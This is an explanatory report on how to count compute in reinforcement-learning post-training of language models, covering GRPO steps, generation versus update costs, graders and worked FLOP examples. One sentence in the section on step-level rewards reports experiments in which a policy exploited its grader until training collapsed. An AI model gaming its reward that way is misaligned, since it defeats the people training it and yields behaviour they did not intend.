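# Measuring compute in reinforcement learning and reasoning-model post-training

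## How reinforcement learning uses compute and why the pretraining formula falls short

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. For language models that learned almost entirely from existing text, a good estimate was six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, also called weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. Since 2024, developers have added a long stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own attempts at tasks, a program or a model grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make better attempts more likely. This is how developers make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes an early example, OpenAI's o1, as the product of RL on GPT-4o, an older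 OpenAI model.

The pretraining formula does not cover reinforcement learning (RL). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Reflection pretrained Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on 23.8 trillion tokens, then ran RL on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and generated over 100 million attempts. The formula converts the token count to arithmetic operations in one line, but it cannot do the same for the number of attempts because their length can vary enormously. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reasoning problems that need from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer. The number of GPUs and the length of the run are not enough to calculate the compute either, because reserved chips do not compute the whole time.

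### Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text and not much else. Lambert shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments of web pages.

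Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but different text. The model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models, which is mostly how it learns the question-and-answer format. SFT compute can be counted the same way as pretraining compute, but the dataset is much smaller.

In RL, the dataset contains only prompts, with no target text, so the system has to produce its own training signal. In the older form, RL from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then use it to score answers. Reasoning models rely more on RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a definite result, such as whether a calculation gives the right number or code passes its tests. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and one complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls, is called a *rollout*.

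### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. A FLOP count measures the amount of computation, but writers often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures chip speed. Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts it as two, to match how chip performance is usually quoted. Combining figures from both conventions without converting them causes a factor-of-two error.

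Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, though chips generally run 8-bit operations faster. This matters more for RL than for pretraining. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) describe generating rollouts in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit as a common setup. With that setup, the same number of FLOP can take quite different amounts of hardware time in generation and in training.

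A GPU-hour is one hour of reserved time on one GPU, the type of chip that does most of this arithmetic, whether the chip is busy or idle. Beam's RL stage comes to about 7.1 million GPU-hours (10,500 GPUs × 28 days × 24 hours) if Reflection reserved all the chips for the full four weeks.

Utilization connects GPU-hours to FLOP. It is the useful arithmetic a run performed, divided by what the reserved hardware could have performed at peak speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the usual formula:

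utilization = (tokens per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. This recomputation keeps the chip busy but adds nothing to the numerator, which counts only the FLOP needed. The formula also assumes that each token is used for training, so anyone who applies it to hardware that only generates text has to use a smaller number of FLOP per token.

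The formula for converting GPU-hours to operations is FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI's ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, or 60,000 GPU-hours. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 30% is a guess, taken from the bottom of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI considers typical of large distributed training runs, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly when it has the information.

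The number of operations per token depends on the model's *active parameters*, written N, which are the weights that the token passes through. In many large models, called mixtures of experts, each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights, and each token passes through only a few of them. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. The larger model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active. Using the total as N would overstate the number of operations by a factor of about 21 for Beam and about 33 for the DeepSeek model.

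### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model multiplies each active weight by one input and adds the product to a running sum. This takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one for the multiplication and one for the addition.

The backward pass works out how a change in each weight would change the error, and it costs twice as much. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide, shows why with a single layer. Let A be the layer's inputs, B its weights, C = AB its outputs, and L the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. The software already has ∂L/∂C from the layer above, and it needs two things from it:

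- ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), the direction in which to change this layer's weights
- ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, which goes down to the layer below so that the calculation can continue there

Each is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the original AB, so each costs another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Two forward and four backward make six. Multiply by N and by the number of training tokens D, and the result is the 6ND rule:

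C ≈ 6ND (here C is total training compute)

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) states the rule in essentially this form, with D written as batch size times number of training steps. For Beam's pretraining, the rule gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, it gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

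The rule leaves out some of the compute used in attention, and this part grows with the length of the text. To relate each token to the others in its context, the model multiplies activations by each other rather than by parameters. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because their contexts were 1,024 tokens long. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that attention uses as much compute as everything else when the context is eight times the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token), or around 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. For language models the threshold is probably twice as long, because a token attends only to the tokens before it. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, halves the attention term for this reason. Newer architectures reduce attention compute further. Most pretraining text is well below either threshold,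 but long reasoning rollouts can reach it, so this omission alone makes the rule less accurate for RL.

The rule works for pretraining because the developer trains a single model on text that exists before training starts, so nobody spends compute on writing it. The developer knows how many tokens there are, and each goes through the model once, forward and backward. If the developer repeats the data, D grows by the same multiple. An outsider can get a decent estimate from two published numbers, the parameter count and the token count.

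### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, is the usual starting point for RL on open-weight models. Chen and colleagues report that most open-weight models are trained with some variant of it. The training system has a *generator* that produces rollouts, an *environment* in which the rollouts run, and a *trainer* that updates the weights. The generator and the trainer often run on separate GPUs.

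A step begins with a batch of prompts. In two of the runs Chen and colleagues describe, a batch held 32 coding problems, and the generator sampled 16 rollouts for each, for a total of 512. The 16 attempts at one problem form a *group*. They differ because the generator picks each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. If the task involves tools, the environment executes the policy's commands and returns the output, and the policy continues from there.

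The environment then grades the rollouts. Suppose it runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 to each rollout that passes and 0 to each that fails, and 4 of the 16 pass. The group average is 0.25. Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus that average, so the passing rollouts get +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25. The standard version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. Some variants skip the division, including the one Meta used for CWM. This choice affects what the policy learns but has a negligible effect on total compute, because the division takes only a few operations on 16 numbers.

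The trainer now runs the policy forward and backward over the rollouts. It makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely, and every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In CWM's training, text from the environment, such as the output of a command, is part of the policy's context, but the trainer masks it out of the loss so the policy does not learn to produce it. Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the generator, and the next batch of rollouts comes from a slightly different model.

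GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, usually another copy of the model, which learns to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't have to run or train a second network, but it needs a group of rollouts for each prompt to calculate its baseline. Chen and colleagues say groups of 8 or 16 are common, and mention 64 for the difficult task of writing low-level GPU code.

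The larger groups make sense because the policy learns about the task only from groups whose rollouts get different results. If all 16 rollouts pass or all 16 fail, each score equals the group average (1 or 0), so every advantage is zero. The trainer multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage, so the group teaches the policy nothing about the task, even though generating it took as much compute as generating a useful one. Many versions add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. This penalty can still move the weights, but it contains no information about which attempts were good.

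How often a group comes out uniform depends on the difficulty of the task. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent, a group of size G is uniform with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With 16 rollouts, this almost never happens on a problem the policy solves half the time, but it happens 44% of the time at a success rate of 95% or 5%. Going from 16 rollouts to 64 reduces the 44% to about 4%, but takes four times as much compute for generation. Training is meant to raise p, so problems that were useful early in a run become less useful later. Chen and colleagues describe a run on problems that were too easy for the model, where every rollout passed on an average of 55% of the problems. Some developers drop uniform groups before the update, as the experiments in *Divergent Paths* (2026) did.

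### Five ways the formula breaks

It is not obvious what D should be in this loop, but counting the tokens in the rollouts works much better than using the size of the dataset. Patel and AJ note that one RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen model took substantial compute even though it used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, a trivial amount of text by pretraining standards. Even with rollout tokens as D, 6ND goes wrong in five ways. First, the system never trains on some of the rollouts it generates. Second, other models run besides the policy. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter per rollout token, rather than 6, to cover generation and one such extra model. Third, a count of GPU arithmetic misses the work done on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that host most environments. Fourth, hardware idles far more than in pretraining,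 and trainers in Chen and colleagues' runs waited for between 30% and 74% of the time. Fifth, several runs can contribute to one model. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialists for different domains, then used more than ten of them as teachers to train the single model it released.

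## Counting operations for generation and gradient updates

A better formula can fix two of those problems, the discarded rollouts and the extra models, by adding up the compute for every pass each token makes through a model. A forward pass still takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and a forward and backward pass together still take 6. In RL, a token can make several of these passes, though a token in a discarded rollout often makes only one.

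### The formula

Let N be the policy's active parameters and T the number of tokens in the rollouts that the trainer uses. The compute is

C = N × T × [2/(1 − d) + 2k + 2r + 6E]

- 2/(1 − d) is generation. The generator runs one forward pass per new token. It keeps a cache of the intermediate results that later tokens need from earlier ones, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again each time. If the system discards a fraction d of the generated tokens before training, the generator has to write T/(1 − d) tokens to leave T.
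- 2k is a second forward pass, in the trainer, to find out how probable each token was under the policy before the update. k is 1 if the trainer does this and 0 if it doesn't.
- 2r is a forward pass through a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy that the penalty for drifting too far uses as its anchor. r is 1 or 0.
- 6E is the update itself, where E is the number of times the trainer goes through each rollout.

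E is easy to confuse with the number of weight updates. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a 32-billion-parameter run in which the generator produced 8,192 rollouts at a time. The trainer split them into 16 mini-batches and used each mini-batch once, so each set of rollouts led to 16 updates with E = 1.

Most published counts are special cases of this formula. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 8N per token, which covers generation and one update. It counts only 6N for solutions written by another model, because the policy didn't generate them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses 10N because it also includes a reference model. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) has no k or r. It multiplies sampled tokens by 2N and updated tokens by 6N, which handles discarded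 rollouts correctly. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses 6N per processed token and has no term for generation, so it misses a quarter of the compute even in the setup that needs the least compute.

The reference term is optional. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the KL penalty and the reference model it requires, and cites other large training runs that did the same. DeepSeek kept a reference model in its 32-billion-parameter run but replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, which affects what the policy learns but not how much compute the reference model's forward pass takes.

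### Why the trainer repeats the forward pass

The update includes a forward pass over text that the generator has already run through the same model. The trainer needs this second pass because computing the gradient for a layer's weights requires the inputs to that layer for every token. The generator overwrites those inputs and keeps only its cache. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), working memory per token during training grows with the number of layers times the model's width, but in a forward-only pass it grows only with the width.

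Recomputing the inputs is easier than saving them, which would take a lot of space. A model of standard design with 48 layers and a width of 7,168 has about 30 billion parameters. For such a model, storing one 16-bit vector per layer for 10 million tokens takes about 7 terabytes, and training needs several vectors per layer.

The separate pass that k stands for uses the trainer to recalculate each token's probability under the policy that generated it. PPO and GRPO divide the token's probability under the current policy by this old probability, and use the ratio to limit how far an update can move the policy. When the ratio gets too far from 1, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement in that direction. The generator already calculated the old probability to pick the token, but the trainer would have calculated a different number.

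Yao, Liu and colleagues found that common generation and training programs can give significantly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, mostly blame rounding in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, which has only 7 bits for the digits of a number. The two programs order their arithmetic slightly differently, so they round differently, and the errors build up over a long rollout. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other causes, such as sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens, text that is split into different tokens when it is tokenized again, and generators that run on slightly old weights.

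The safest solution is to have the trainer compute the old probabilities itself before the first update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this probability p and the generator's q. The current probability divided by p measures how far the update has moved the policy, and p divided by q measures how much the trainer and generator differ. An algorithm that uses the two ratios separately needs p, so k = 1. Qi and colleagues say the extra pass adds about 25% to training compute, which is consistent with adding 2N to 8N.

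There are also ways to get k = 0. Khatri and colleagues divide the trainer's current probability directly by q. verl, an open-source RL framework, calls this "bypass" mode and also supports computing p separately, which it calls "decoupled" mode. Treating q as if it were p doesn't work, and verl's *Rollout Correction* links this mistake to collapsed training runs. Another option is to remove the mismatch between p and q. Qi and colleagues nearly eliminate it by switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with 10 bits for the digits. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes low-level GPU code that makes the two programs' results identical to the last bit, at least for an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs.

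The trainer can also skip the pass if it makes only one update per batch, because the old policy and the current policy are then the same. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, count 10N per token for this reason, and 12N if the trainer runs the pass anyway. DeepSeek's run couldn't have used this shortcut, because it had 16 mini-batches and the weights had changed 15 times before the trainer reached the last one.

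### A worked example

For example, a policy with 30 billion active parameters that generates 1,024 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each produces 10.24 million tokens, so N × T is about 3.1 × 10¹⁷. If the system uses every rollout once, recomputes the old probabilities and has a reference model (d = 0, E = k = r = 1), then generation, the recomputed probabilities and the reference model take about 6.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each, and the update takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The total is 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 12N per token. The 6ND rule gives only the compute for the update, which is half the total.

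If the system discards 60% of the rollouts it generates, it must generate 2,560 to train on the same 1,024. Generation rises to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the total to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 15N per trained token.

The 15N figure applies per trained token. If 1,024 is the number of rollouts *generated*, only about 410 reach the trainer and the total is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 6N per generated token, which happens to match the pretraining rule. Multiplying the generated tokens by 15N would give a figure 2.5 times too high. A developer who publishes a token count without saying which tokens it covers leaves outsiders with this 2.5-fold uncertainty.

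| Setup | d | k | r | E | FLOP per active parameter per trained token | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and update only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 25% |
| With a reference model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20% |
| With a reference model and recomputed probabilities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 17% |
| The same, with two passes over the data | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 11% |
| Generation and update only, 60% discarded | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 45% |
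| With a reference model and recomputed probabilities, 60% discarded | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 33% |

The formula assumes that the system discards rollouts before the trainer or the reference model processes them. If it discards them later, the 2k and 2r terms also need dividing by 1 − d.

Rollout counts can be a misleading measure of compute. Latif and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies, which makes 30 slightly randomized copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the weights toward the copies that did better. Evolution strategies never runs a backward pass, so it takes only 2N FLOP per token. It used 90,000 rollouts, against 19,200 for GRPO. But the GRPO run took more compute, 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP against 3.4 × 10¹⁷, because it used five times as much compute per token and its rollouts were longer.

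### Attention in long rollouts

Like the 6ND rule, this formula leaves out the part of attention that grows with context. Besta and colleagues' equations put it at 4 × L × c × h FLOP for a forward pass on one token, where L is the number of layers, h the width, and c the number of tokens already in the context. Over a rollout of n tokens, c averages about n/2, so the average is 2Lnh per token. The parameters cost 2N per token, so attention raises the cost of a forward pass by a factor of

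1 + Lnh/N

Attention also takes about twice as many operations in the backward pass as in the forward pass, so the same factor applies to every term in the formula.

For the 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers and a width of 7,168, the factor is about 1.11 at 10,000 tokens, which raises the total in the worked example from 3.7 × 10¹⁸ to 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 100,000 tokens the factor is about 2.15, so rollouts that are ten times as long take about 19 times as much compute.

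The average rollout length isn't quite enough to calculate the operation count, because attention operations grow with the square of the length. If half the rollouts have 2,000 tokens and half have 18,000, the average is still 10,000, but attention adds 19% instead of 11%. RL rollouts vary a lot in length, so an estimate based on the average will usually be a bit low.

The model's design can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much compute as the parameters at a context of about 50,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B, but at only about 5,000 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's model compresses its cache heavily to save memory, which adds arithmetic whenever it generates a token. The trainer can avoid most of this arithmetic because it processes a long sequence at once and can decompress the cache first. So for this kind of model, the correction for attention is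 much larger for generation than for the update. Epoch AI's estimate for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on V3, uses 4 FLOP per active parameter for each generated token instead of 2.

Detailed attention formulas can introduce new errors. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) gives a formula that includes a term for sequence length. For a Llama model, its constants add up to 6 FLOP per parameter, which already covers the forward and backward passes, but the formula then multiplies the result by 4 for training tokens. As printed, it gives about four times the standard count for those tokens.

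### Value models

PPO also trains a second network, the value model. It runs forward over each rollout to produce its predictions and is then updated in the same way as the policy, which adds 2 + 6E FLOP per value-model parameter per token. If the value model is the same size as the policy and E = 1, the total in the worked example rises from 12N to 20N.

A PPO run doesn't necessarily use two-thirds more compute than a GRPO run, because PPO doesn't need groups and could use fewer rollouts per prompt. The compute needed to find good settings also differs. In its R1 supplement, DeepSeek compared the two on a math task with a small model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual default, but came close after careful tuning, which also takes compute.

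Memory is a more immediate problem. The classic PPO setup keeps four models in memory at once, namely the policy, reference, reward and value models (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The policy and value models also need memory for gradients and optimizer state.

### Prompts, tool outputs and multi-turn tasks

So far, every token in a rollout has been one that the policy wrote. Real rollouts also contain the prompt and any text that came back from tools. The policy has to process this text even though it didn't generate it, and a more general version of the formula counts tokens by where they go:

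C = N × [2 × (tokens through the generator) + (2k + 2r + 6E) × (tokens through the trainer)]

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the generator writes 16 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. The generator can process the prompt once and reuse the cached result for all 16 rollouts, for a total of 162,000 tokens. The trainer usually processes the prompt again with each rollout, for a total of 192,000. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts the prompt in every rollout for both generation and training, while Latif and colleagues leave it out of both. This choice hardly changes the total for short math problems, but it can change it a lot for a coding task whose prompt includes several files.

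Masking tool outputs out of the loss, as Meta did for CWM, saves only a little computation at the final layer. The trainer still has to run the tool outputs forward because the tokens that the policy writes afterwards depend on them. The gradient also has to flow back through the tool outputs to reach the weights that processed them.

In tasks with many turns, compute depends heavily on whether the generator keeps its cache. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns, writing 200 tokens and receiving 600 from a tool in each. The full rollout has 40,000 tokens, of which the policy wrote 10,000. With a cache, the generator processes each token once. If it drops the cache while it waits for the tool, perhaps because other rollouts need the memory, it has to reprocess the entire history at every turn, for a total of about 990,000 tokens. With k = r = E = 1, this raises the total compute for the rollout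 from about 480,000N to 2.4 million N, most of it for generation.

If the agent software deletes old reasoning or summarizes the history between turns, the rollout is no longer one continuous text. The trainer may then also have to process each turn with its own copy of the context.

In the setup that Khatri and colleagues prefer, the generator receives new weights in the middle of a rollout and keeps using the cache computed with the old ones. Recomputing the cache would make it match the new weights, but would add another forward pass over the sequence so far.

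### Speculative decoding and recomputed activations

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model, or an extra part of the main model, propose the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass, keeps those before the first wrong one, and adds one token of its own. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) applies this method to rollouts. DeepSeek also used it for R1, with a component of the model itself proposing the tokens.

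Speculative decoding saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. If the main model checks three guesses per pass and accepts two on average, it processes four positions to produce three tokens. Generation then takes about 2.7N operations per token instead of 2N, plus those needed to produce the guesses. In the worked example, the total would rise from 12N to about 12.7N, so an outsider who didn't know about the speculation would still estimate it nearly correctly.

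Like the usual definition of utilization, the formula leaves out the recomputation that trainers do to save memory. Recomputing all activations (the layer inputs that the backward pass needs) adds 2N operations per token for each pass over the data, which raises the hardware's total in the worked example from 12N to 14N per token. Latif and colleagues' 10N also leaves out recomputation, although their trainer had it turned on. Anyone estimating operations from GPU-hours needs to know whether their utilization figure counts recomputation.

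### Group size, length and filtering

Group size affects the split between generation and updates only when the system filters out uniform groups, because larger groups are less often uniform. Otherwise, using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 doubles every term in the formula and leaves the split unchanged.

In the earlier example, the policy solves a problem 95% of the time. If the system discards the uniform groups (44% of groups of 16), generation takes 3.6N operations per trained token, or 26% of the total (with k = r = E = 1). With groups of 64, generation falls to 2.1N operations per trained token, or 17% of the total, but the total per prompt is much higher than with groups of 16.

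Before training a 7-billion-parameter math model, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (*sGPO*, 2026) sampled eight of its answers to each of 14,116 problems. All eight answers were wrong on 37.6% of the problems, and more than three-quarters were right on another 9.1%. After one round of training, the second figure had risen to 34.4%, so a filter would have more problems to discard.

They used these measurements to drop the easy problems and most of the impossible ones, and to assign the rest group sizes of two, four or eight. The sampling took 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and training took 7.3 × 10¹⁸. The standard method, with groups of eight for every problem, took 22.3 × 10¹⁸ for similar accuracy. The method saves compute because a token that the system only generates takes 2N FLOP, while one that it also trains on takes 12N. Their 12N is a count of 10N plus 2N for overhead, not for a separate pass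 to compute old probabilities. Doubling the standard method's group size to 16 raised its compute by 61% and its best accuracy by about two percentage points.

The compute for a step also depends on whether the system refills the batch after filtering. Some systems train on whatever is left, so the batch shrinks and the step uses less compute. Others keep generating until the batch is full again, which uses more. The value of d can be the same in both cases, as can the compute per trained token, but in the worked example the step uses 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with the smaller batch and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ with the refilled one.

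The fraction d has to be a fraction of tokens, not rollouts. If a system discards the 10% of rollouts that hit a length limit of 30,000 tokens, and the others average 8,000, it discards 29% of its tokens. Filtering out problems that are too easy probably discards a smaller share of tokens than of rollouts, since the policy tends to solve these problems in few tokens.

Longer rollouts increase attention compute for both generation and gradient updates, so in most models they barely change the split in FLOP between the two. DeepSeek-V3's design is an exception. Longer rollouts have a much bigger effect on the split in time.

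### Why generation takes so much of the time

In most rows of the table, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP or less. It still often takes the largest share of the time, because GPUs run it very inefficiently.

The trainer works on complete rollouts, so it can process thousands of tokens at once and use each weight it reads from memory for all of them. The generator has to finish token 500 before it can start token 501, so for every new token it has to read all the weights it uses again. It can share each read across many rollouts by generating them at the same time. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each time the generator reads a 16-bit weight, it reads two bytes and performs two operations per rollout, so it needs about 300 simultaneous rollouts to keep the chip busy.

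Memory usually runs out first, because each rollout needs its own cache and can share only the prompt's part of it. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes about 14 gigabytes in the original transformer design, or 1.7 gigabytes if the model stores an eighth as much, as many current models do. Even at the smaller size, 300 rollouts need over 500 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. The GPU also has to read these caches for each new token, and with 35 such rollouts it reads as much cache data as weight data. Epoch AI therefore describes most models, though again not DeepSeek-V3, as limited by memory when they generate text with a long context.

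Training also has to wait for the longest rollout to finish. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's R1 service, 10,000 tokens take over three minutes and 100,000 take more than half an hour. Extra GPUs let more rollouts run in parallel but do little to speed up a single one. As the short rollouts finish, fewer remain to share each reading of the weights, so generation becomes even less efficient.

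nano-verl's *Recipe* gives timings for a 7-billion-parameter math model. Generation took 43% of each step, the pass for old probabilities 12% and the update 38%. The last two are close to the 1:3 ratio that the formula predicts. But generation took more than three times as long as the pass for old probabilities, which is also a single forward pass. That run used Nvidia's H20, a chip with fast memory and relatively slow arithmetic, so generation would probably take a larger share on an H100.

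Besta and colleagues point out that a system can send finished rollouts for grading while longer ones are still being generated, though this uses more memory. The overlap shortens the step but does not reduce the number of operations.

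## Reward models, verifiers, judges and environments

The formula in the previous section covers the policy and its reference model, but not the grading of rollouts or the software they run in. Grading can take anywhere from almost no compute to several times as much as generation. The amount depends on whether the grader is a program or a model and, if it is a model, on its size and how much text it generates.

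### Answer matching and unit tests

The grader that uses the least compute compares a rollout's final answer with a stored one. DeepSeek graded R1's math problems this way, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports timings for RL with verifiable rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model. Over 150 steps, generation took 0.99 hours and reward computation took 0.003 hours (about 11 seconds), which is small enough to safely leave out of a compute estimate.

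Unit tests take longer because the grader has to run the policy's code. They still involve very few floating-point operations, but GPUs may have to wait for them. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the service that runs environments for coding agents at Amazon. They traced 3,734 training steps to find which rollout the trainer was waiting for and what that rollout was doing. Running tests accounted for 8–11% of step time when the system ran one test suite per rollout, and 38% when it ran two. Faster tests wouldn't necessarily save that much time, because the trainer might then wait for a different rollout.

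Both methods need a definite result to check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. For proofs, essays and open-ended questions, the grader usually has to be a model.

### The compute of a model grader

A grader's weights normally stay fixed during the run, so it only needs forward passes. Each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, whether the grader reads it or writes it:

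grading compute = 2 × M × (R + W) × G

M is the number of active parameters in the grader, R and W are the numbers of tokens it reads and writes per grading, and G is the number of gradings.

A conventional reward model reads the rollout once and outputs a number, so W is zero. A judge writes its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such judges usually perform better on unfamiliar tasks but need much more compute.

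In the earlier worked example, a policy with 30 billion active parameters generated 1,024 rollouts of 10,000 tokens. Generation took 6.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP out of a total of 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A reward model with 3 billion parameters that reads every rollout would use 2 × 3 billion × 10,000 × 1,024 ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the generation compute and less than 2% of the total.

If we replace it with a judge that has 100 billion active parameters, reads the whole rollout and writes 5,000 tokens about it, grading takes 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is five times as much as generation, and it raises the total from 3.7 × 10¹⁸ to 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

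If the judge reads each rollout in full and grades it once, the ratio of grading to generation is

(M/N) × (1 + W/n)

where N is the policy's active parameters and n is the length of the rollout. A judge as large as the policy therefore matches generation just by reading. A judge that writes half as many tokens as it reads matches it with only 20 billion parameters in this example. To match the compute of the whole step, including the update, it would need 120 billion.

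The judge doesn't always read the policy's full output. If the system removes the reasoning, so that the judge reads only a 500-token final answer, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens, the 100-billion-parameter judge uses about half as much compute as the policy's generation.

G can also differ from the number of rollouts that reach the trainer. A system can discard an unfinished rollout without grading it, but it must grade a whole group to learn whether all the scores are the same. If it discards 60% of the rollouts after grading, it must grade 2,560 to keep 1,024. The large judge then uses 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while everything else uses 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Running the judge several times on each rollout and averaging the scores multiplies G again.

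### Grading each step, or comparing answers

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a rollout instead of only the result. This need not take more compute, because a model that outputs numbers can score every step in a single pass. A judge that writes about each step takes much more. Suppose a rollout has 10,000 tokens and 50 steps, and a judge with 100 billion active parameters writes 300 tokens about each step, or 15,000 in total. With a cache, the judge reads 10,000 tokens and uses about 8 times as much compute as the policy used to write the rollout. If the system instead sends the rollout so far as a new request at every step, without a cache, the judge reads 255,000 tokens and uses about 90 times as much compute as the policy.

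It is unclear how much grading individual reasoning steps helps in RL, so an outsider shouldn't assume that a developer does it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites math experiments in which rewards for steps alone led the policy to exploit the grader until training collapsed, and others in which step rewards helped.

Some judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. Scoring a group of 16 rollouts takes 16 gradings, but comparing every pair takes 120, and each comparison requires reading two rollouts. Judges also tend to favor an answer because of its position, so a careful developer runs each comparison in both orders, which brings the total to 240. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, but its result can depend on how the rollouts are paired. The survey describes separate scores as more natural for RL, since GRPO needs a number for each rollout.

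### How DeepSeek graded R1's rollouts

DeepSeek's system for R1 combined programs and models. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it had four modules:

- The rollout module generated the rollouts.
- The inference module loaded the reward model and the reference model and ran a forward pass of each over the rollouts.
- The rule-based module ran code, matched answers and checked formatting.
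- The training module updated the policy.

The three modules that used GPUs ran one at a time, and each moved its models to system memory or disk when it finished. The rule-based module needed no GPU memory but was slow, so DeepSeek ran it at the same time as the rollout and inference modules. The overlap hid the delay but did not reduce the CPU work.

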